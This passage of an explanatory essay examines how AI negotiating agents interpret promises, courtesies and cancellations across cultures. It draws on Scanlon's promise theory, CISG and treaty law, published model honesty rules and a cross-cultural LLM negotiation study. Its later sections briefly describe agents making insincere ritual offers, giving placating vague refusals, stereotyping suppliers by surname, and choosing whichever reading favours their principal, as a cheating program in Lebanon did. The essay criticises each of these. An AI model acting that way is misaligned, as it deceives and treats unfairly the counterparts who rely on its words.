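- Either can release: *W* = {{Ana}, {Bea}}
- Both must agree: *W* = {{Ana, Bea}}
- Only Ana, the elder, decides: *W* = {{Ana}}

If Ana and Bea must both agree to cancel and only Bea has, the agent should wait to hear from Ana before delivering the piano or dropping the order.

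GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise every time the promisee's manager cancelled it directly. That is correct in a firm where managers may cancel their staff's requests, and Wei and colleagues left those cases out of the accuracy scores when no policy covered them. But their explicit policy always denied managers this power by default. They could test whether models follow the stated rule or a prior assumption about rank by running the same episodes under two other policies, one that lets the eldest family member decide and one that requires everyone's consent.

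Outside an experiment, the agent seldom has such a policy for the other side, and it can't infer one from a family's surname or a firm's country. When it makes the promise, it can ask, "If your plans change, who should we hear from?" and record the answer in the ledger. The question is easier to answer then than after one sister has cancelled and the other is waiting for the piano.

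## Which norm should an AI negotiator follow when the parties' norms differ?

Before an agent can record a commitment in a ledger, it has to decide what the words meant. Suppose the supplier wrote "We will do our best to deliver by the 30th," the buyer's agent cancelled its backup order, and the parts arrived eight days late. The two firms learned to read such sentences in different places, so they may disagree about whether the supplier broke a promise. The agent could follow one of four rules:

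- Hold everyone to the literal words.
- Interpret the words by the speaker's own convention.
- Hold the speaker to the expectation they knowingly raised in the hearer.
- Agree on a convention before saying anything important.

### Literal words

Literal reading works best when people who never met the speakers have to rely on the text. For example, a bank that has to pay a seller on receipt of shipping documents checks the wording of those documents, because it knows nothing about how the two firms usually talk. Literal reading also treats everyone alike, so an agent does not have to guess where a counterpart comes from.

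Reading promises literally fails with the Iranian taxi driver, who loses his fare if the passenger believes him. In the delivery case, "we will do our best" literally promises only effort, so a supplier that tried hard would owe nothing more, which would be wrong if the two companies had treated the phrase as a firm yes for ten years. A bilingual agreement can also have two literal meanings, as Menelik's treaty with Italy did.

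### The speaker's convention

The speaker's convention is usually the right one to use if the hearer knows it. A host who understands that "let's see, I'll try" is a refusal can set one fewer place at the table. Treating those words as a promise would hold the guest to an obligation she never took on.

A hearer who doesn't know the convention, such as the foreigner who waits all Saturday for help with a roof, has no such protection. Speakers can also abuse this rule by citing a convention only after they fail to deliver. A supplier whose parts are late can claim that nobody where it comes from would take those words as a promise, and the buyer would struggle to disprove this.

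### The expectation a speaker knowingly raises

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that a person can be obligated to do what he promised even without a shared convention, which makes his account useful when the parties' norms differ. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) discusses one of his examples. Two strangers with no common customs stand on opposite banks of a river, each with the other's weapon on his side. The first man leads the second to believe that they will return each other's weapons, gets his spear back, and walks off without returning the second man's boomerang. He has wronged the second man, even though they share no practice of promising.

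Scanlon's rule for promises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in full, has six conditions. Applied to the delivery, they are:

1. The supplier voluntarily and intentionally leads the buyer to expect the parts by the 30th.
2. The supplier knows that the buyer wants to be assured of this.
3. The supplier is trying to give that assurance and has good reason to believe it has succeeded.
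4. The buyer knows that the supplier has these intentions and beliefs.
5. The supplier intends the buyer to know this, and knows that the buyer does.
6. The buyer knows that the supplier has this knowledge and intention.

If all six hold, the supplier must deliver unless the buyer agrees otherwise or the supplier has some special justification.

Suppose the buyer had written, "If you are sure of the 30th, we will cancel our backup order today," and the supplier had answered, "We will do our best. Please go ahead and cancel." On Scanlon's account, the supplier owes the parts, because it knew the buyer would take this reply as a commitment to the 30th and wanted the buyer to do so. It owes them even though it literally promised only effort and its words would be a courtesy at home.

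It would owe them even if the buyer had never had a backup order to cancel. Scanlon imagines a man who asks someone to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. The man would have done nothing differently without the promise, but it still binds because he wanted assurance.

Scanlon has other principles for people who raise expectations without giving this kind of assurance. According to Pomona College, these principles let the speaker warn the hearer or compensate them for their losses. A supplier that learns on the 10th that the buyer misunderstood a courtesy could therefore meet its duty by telling the buyer at once, while the buyer can still order elsewhere.

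Scanlon's account has trouble with a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. He raises no expectation, so he seems to owe nothing, and a supplier that was always late would likewise owe less than a punctual one. In *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, Encarnacion (2024) raises the related objection that the theory wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises at all. On this theory, a buyer who distrusted everyone from a certain country could also, by that prejudice alone, prevent a supplier there from making a binding promise. A negotiator can avoid this by considering what a reasonable hearer would have expected.

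The philosophers Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace raised a different objection, that Scanlon's account is circular. The supplier has to deliver because the buyer expects delivery, but the buyer expects delivery because the supplier has to deliver. Encarnacion defends Scanlon against this objection. The circularity is less of a problem in trade, where a buyer can also expect delivery because the supplier wants next month's order.

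Scanlon's conditions are of limited use to an AI negotiator mainly because they require so much shared knowledge. If each firm innocently assumes its own convention, the supplier doesn't know what expectation it has raised, so the buyer can claim at most a warning or some compensation. This kind of misunderstanding is probably common between cultures.

### Agreeing on a convention first

Two firms starting a long project can prevent many of these disputes by agreeing on one sentence: "In our messages, only the word 'confirm' creates an obligation." Two AI agents could agree on this rule in seconds, and both sides could then be as polite as they like without committing themselves by accident.

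Defining terms explicitly is less suitable for a taxi ride, because asking the driver whether he means his offer spoils the courtesy. It can also make a negotiation fail when the parties can accept a text only if nobody defines it, as with the Syrian opposition and the word "ceasefire". And the stronger party will often write the definitions. For example, a large buyer could give a small supplier a glossary in which "we will do our best" means "we guarantee".

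### How courts choose

The 1980 UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods combines these rules in a fixed order. It governs many sales between businesses in different countries unless the parties opt out. Under Article 8, a court interprets a statement by the speaker's intent if the hearer knew that intent or "could not have been unaware" of it. Otherwise, it asks how a reasonable person of the same kind as the hearer would have understood the statement in the same circumstances. Either way, it considers the negotiations, the parties' past practices, trade usages and what the parties did afterwards.

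According to UNCITRAL's digest of court decisions (2004), whoever claims that the hearer knew the speaker's intent has to prove it, and a secret intention is irrelevant. Most cases therefore depend on how a reasonable hearer would have understood the speaker. The supplier could rely on its home convention only if it could show that the buyer knew the convention or could hardly have been unaware of it.

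Evidence of what both sides meant can still matter. In 1998 an American appeal court considered the case of a Florida tile retailer that had signed an Italian manufacturer's order form. The retailer's president could not read Italian, and terms on the back restricted complaints about defects. Witnesses from both sides swore that neither company had meant those terms to apply, and the court ruled that this evidence counted.

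UNCITRAL also describes two cases about when courtesy becomes commitment. In the first, a seller could have rejected a claim about defective goods because the buyer had complained too late. Instead, it negotiated over damages for about 15 months and offered nearly seven times the value of the goods. Germany's highest civil court held that the buyer could reasonably conclude that the seller would not invoke the deadline. In the second, a Zurich court held that a seller's willingness to discuss a complaint was not enough to support that conclusion. An agent is therefore unlikely to give up any rights by answering a complaint politely, but it might if it bargains over compensation for a year.

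Article 9 binds the parties to any usages (customs) they have agreed to and any practices they have established between themselves. Unless they agree otherwise, it also binds them to usages that they knew or should have known and that traders in that kind of international business widely know and regularly observe. If two firms have treated "we will do our best" as a firm yes for ten years, that could count as a practice between them. A custom that only firms in the supplier's region follow would not bind a foreign buyer under the rule on international usages.

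Smythe (2016) argues that when these rules leave a sentence ambiguous, courts should choose the reading that promotes reasonable standards of fair dealing in the trade. The convention predates AI negotiators and has no special test for software hearers. A court would probably consider what a firm in the buyer's trade would have understood, since the agent was acting for such a firm.

Treaty law gives the text more weight. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, states interpret a treaty in good faith by the ordinary meaning of its terms, in their context and in light of its purpose. A term has a special meaning only if the parties intended one. When a treaty has official texts in several languages, Article 33 gives each text equal authority unless the parties have agreed that one prevails. Readers presume that a term means the same in every text. If a real difference remains, they adopt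 the meaning that best reconciles the texts, given the treaty's purpose. This rule would have been a good argument for treating Menelik's clause as an option, because both texts allowed him to use Italy's services and only one required it.

The difference between the two bodies of law makes sense, because a treaty also guides officials and later governments who did not take part in the negotiations. An AI negotiator could similarly give the final contract its ordinary meaning, but interpret the messages leading up to it as a reasonable person in the hearer's position would. If the contract has two language versions, the agent should propose a clause stating which one prevails.

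### When is it worth asking?

Deciding what the supplier owes won't get the buyer's production line running again, so before the 30th the buyer's agent also has to decide whether to order backup parts and whether to ask the supplier what it meant.

Suppose a failed delivery would cost the buyer $100,000, and a $20,000 backup order would remove the risk. Delivery is 95% likely if the supplier's words are binding and 50% likely if they are only polite. The agent estimates from the supplier's past messages that there is a 70% chance the words are binding.

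Without a backup, the expected loss is

0.7 × (0.05 × 100) + 0.3 × (0.50 × 100) = 3.5 + 15 = 18.5

This is slightly less than the 20 that a backup costs, so an agent that couldn't ask would go without one. If it asks and gets a truthful answer, it can order the backup only when the words were polite:

0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 3.5 + 6 = 9.5

Asking is therefore worth 9, less any harm to face. The table shows how this changes with the agent's confidence that the words bind.

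| Chance that the words bind | Best choice without asking | Expected loss without asking | Expected loss after asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | No backup | 7.25 | 5.75 | 1.5 |
| 70% | No backup | 18.5 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 50% | Backup | 20 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 10% | Backup | 20 | 18.5 | 1.5 |

Asking is worth the most (10) when the chance is two-thirds, because the agent is then indifferent between ordering a backup and going without one. Asking about every vague phrase would annoy people for very little gain. The agent should ask when the answer could change an expensive decision.

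Harm to face can cancel out the gain from asking. If future trade with the supplier is worth $45,000 to the buyer, and asking carries a 10% chance of ending the relationship, the question costs $4,500 on average and is still worthwhile. At 20%, the average cost is $9,000, which leaves no gain.

The calculation also assumes a truthful answer, but a supplier that was only being polite may feel obliged to say, "Yes, of course it's firm." If a fraction *f* of such suppliers say this, the value of asking falls to 9 × (1 − *f*), which is 6 if a third of them do and zero if they all do. As with the discount, the agent might get better answers by making the truth easier to tell, for example by asking, "Would it help you if we ordered some of the parts elsewhere this month?" A confident supplier can say there's no need, but if it accepts out of politeness, it may be disappointed to lose part of the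 order.

### Can an AI agent make an offer it does not mean?

An agent that interprets other people's courtesies generously may still have to be stricter about its own. Suppose it is buying rugs from an Iranian dealer whose side owes a $40 packing charge. Custom might call for the agent to tell him not to worry about the charge, expecting him to insist on paying.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets a strict standard of honesty for its Claude models. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. This includes telling white lies, such as claiming to love an unwanted gift, and using technically true statements to create a false impression. These norms cover only sincere assertions, not performative ones, which both speakers know do not directly express the speaker's own views. Claude may also answer within a framework that is clear from context,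 for example by explaining what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot.

A ritual offer to someone who knows the ritual seems to fit these exemptions. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes a similar view of human honesty. Mowshowitz says in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that a false statement is not a lie if both sides have agreed that such statements may be false, as in a game of Diplomacy. Elsewhere, Mowshowitz discusses a draft rule against lying that would exempt "statements generally understood to be pleasantries".

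The argument has two weaknesses in a negotiation. First, it may not be enough for the dealer to know the custom. He also needs to believe that the agent knows it, and he could reasonably take an offer from a foreign company's software literally. Second, unlike a compliment, an offer can create an obligation when someone accepts it. If the dealer thanks the agent and doesn't pay, the agent can't reasonably object that it made the offer only to be polite.

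A safer rule is to make a ritual offer only if the principal would honour it. If 5% of dealers accept a $40 courtesy offer, each offer costs the principal an average of $2. The agent can then observe the custom without deceiving anyone, including a dealer who takes the offer literally. It should not make the same offer for a $40,000 shipment.

Polite refusals are harder to reconcile with the constitution. Anthropic treats deliberately vague answers meant to placate people or avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. So an agent that has already decided to refuse a discount should not say "we'll consider it". Even a Japanese counterpart could not be sure this was a refusal. "That would be difficult for us at this price" is better, if it is true. Many Japanese listeners would take it as a no, and a foreigner would at least learn that the discount is unlikely.

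An agent can also withhold information. If a supplier asks whether $10 is the most the buyer will pay, Claude may decline to answer. OpenAI's (2025) published rules for its models similarly favored refusing over lying, but they allowed a lie as a last resort when it was strictly necessary to protect information that higher-level instructions explicitly marked as confidential. A buyer might have tried to use this exception for its price limit, because refusing to answer can suggest that the limit is above $10. A supplier that later learned about the lie would probably object even if the rules allowed it.

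OpenAI replaced those rules on 29 October 2026 with a version built around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. By default, the model should also follow relevant social norms. In a negotiation, that default could support making the ritual offer, but honesty would limit the offer to people whom it would not mislead. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should also follow the spirit as well as the letter of its instructions, and seek clarification when needed. It would therefore make sense for the agent to ask its principal in advance which courtesies it may offer.

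Another reason for strictness, according to Anthropic, is that Claude talks to so many people that even a well-meant lie can damage trust in it elsewhere. A rug dealer who lost money over an agent's empty courtesy might distrust the next agent running on the same model, even if it worked for a different company.

### What can go wrong when an agent adapts?

An agent that adapts to conventions may start to guess them from a person's name. Suppose two suppliers have equally good records and both write "We will do our best" in English. The agent lowers its estimate of the chance that one supplier's words are binding from 70% to 50% because of that supplier's surname. In the delivery example, this raises the expected loss without a backup from 18.5 to 27.5, so the agent orders a backup for that supplier but not for the other. If the agent also gives that supplier fewer orders, the supplier will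 have fewer chances to prove the guess wrong.

OpenAI's example of the fairness this would violate is that a model should give the same mathematical proof the same score whether the student is called Mike or Maria. An agent can still use what it knows about a language. The phrase *kentō shimasu* is some evidence of a refusal whoever says it. A Japanese surname at the end of an English email is much weaker evidence of what "we will consider it" means.

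Another danger is that the agent chooses whichever convention benefits its principal. It might treat the supplier's "we will do our best" as a guarantee and its own as a courtesy, or accept a ritual discount on the grounds that the supplier offered it. The program that cheated a trusting player in Lebanon used its country data in much the same way. A company could test for this bias by running the same negotiation twice with the roles reversed. If the agent's reading of a phrase always favours the side it represents, it is choosing the reading for advantage and using culture to justify it. The agent should also record its interpretation when it receives the message, before it knows which reading would benefit its principal.

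Asking for clarification can also do harm when both sides want to leave something vague. A mediator can check whether they do by privately asking each side how it reads the clause and how it thinks the other side reads it. If both correctly describe the disagreement, the ambiguity is probably deliberate and the mediator can leave it alone. If one side wrongly thinks they agree, the mediator should make sure that side learns of the disagreement before it signs. The mediator needs to settle what it may disclose before asking, or it could learn of a dangerous misunderstanding that it has promised to keep secret.

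### Could models of two cultures negotiate a shared norm?

An AI system might try to negotiate a new norm that both parties could accept, instead of choosing between their existing ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a method for doing this with values, and their preprint, *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025), explains the details. The researchers trained eight models on answers to the World Values Survey from Iraq, the United States, Russia, Mexico, China, Denmark, Spain and Thailand. The training data kept the proportion of people who gave each answer, so it included minority views.

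Two models then negotiate over a disputed question, and the researchers had 457 of these. Each model starts with a few guidelines, such as "respect sovereignty", and gives each one a weight. It also scores possible new guidelines:

*U* = *α* × consistency + *β* × acceptance + *γ* × novelty

Consistency is how closely a guideline resembles the model's original position, and acceptance is how closely it resembles the other side's current guidelines. Novelty is how much it differs from the model's earlier proposals. The researchers weighted these 5:5:2. In each round, the system finds a Nash equilibrium, a pair of weightings where neither model can raise its score by changing only its own. Each model then looks for a new guideline that would raise its score. The negotiation ends when neither can find one.

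Across seven pairs of countries, this method averaged 84% on the researchers' measure of acceptance, compared with 41% for an ordinary debate between the models. It averaged 56% on a measure of how far the models kept their original values, compared with 50% for debate. Ordinary debates between the American and Thai models drifted towards the American position, while this method produced results closer to the middle.

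The acceptance measure depends on perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. It measures whether the two models' responses have become more similar in perplexity, not whether Iraqis or Americans would accept the result. The formula printed in the preprint would give a lower score when the gap shrinks, so the published percentages presumably measure the reduction. The 2026 version adds large human studies. Its abstract reports that these also favour the method, and that training models on the negotiations reduced the cultural distance between them by up to 95.53%. Such training could help a system draft a neutral statement, but a model that has lost most of its cultural differences may be worse at predicting what a particular supplier means.

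A Nash equilibrium does not guarantee a good or fair result either, as with the selfish diners who all order the expensive dish. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the American and Iraqi models discussed whether leaders should publicly criticise another country's immigration policies that affect their own citizens. The American model began with yes and the Iraqi model with no, but both ended with no, weighting respect for sovereignty at 0.62 and 0.61. That may be reasonable, but only the American model changed its answer.

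The method is also a way to negotiate values, but the buyer and the supplier need to know who owes what. They might agree that reliability matters and still disagree about whether a strike excuses a late delivery. The scoring system is poorly suited to such details because it compares guidelines by the general similarity of their sentences. "We guarantee delivery by the 30th" and "We will try to deliver by the 30th" would probably score as very similar, although only the first commits the supplier to that date.

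In a version for commitments, the two agents could propose definitions of "confirm", "try" and "excused delay", then score each definition by how much their principals would lose under it in cases such as a strike or a shortage. The principals would still have to approve the result, because two models can agree on what a culture means by "try" without the agreement of the supplier who wrote the word.
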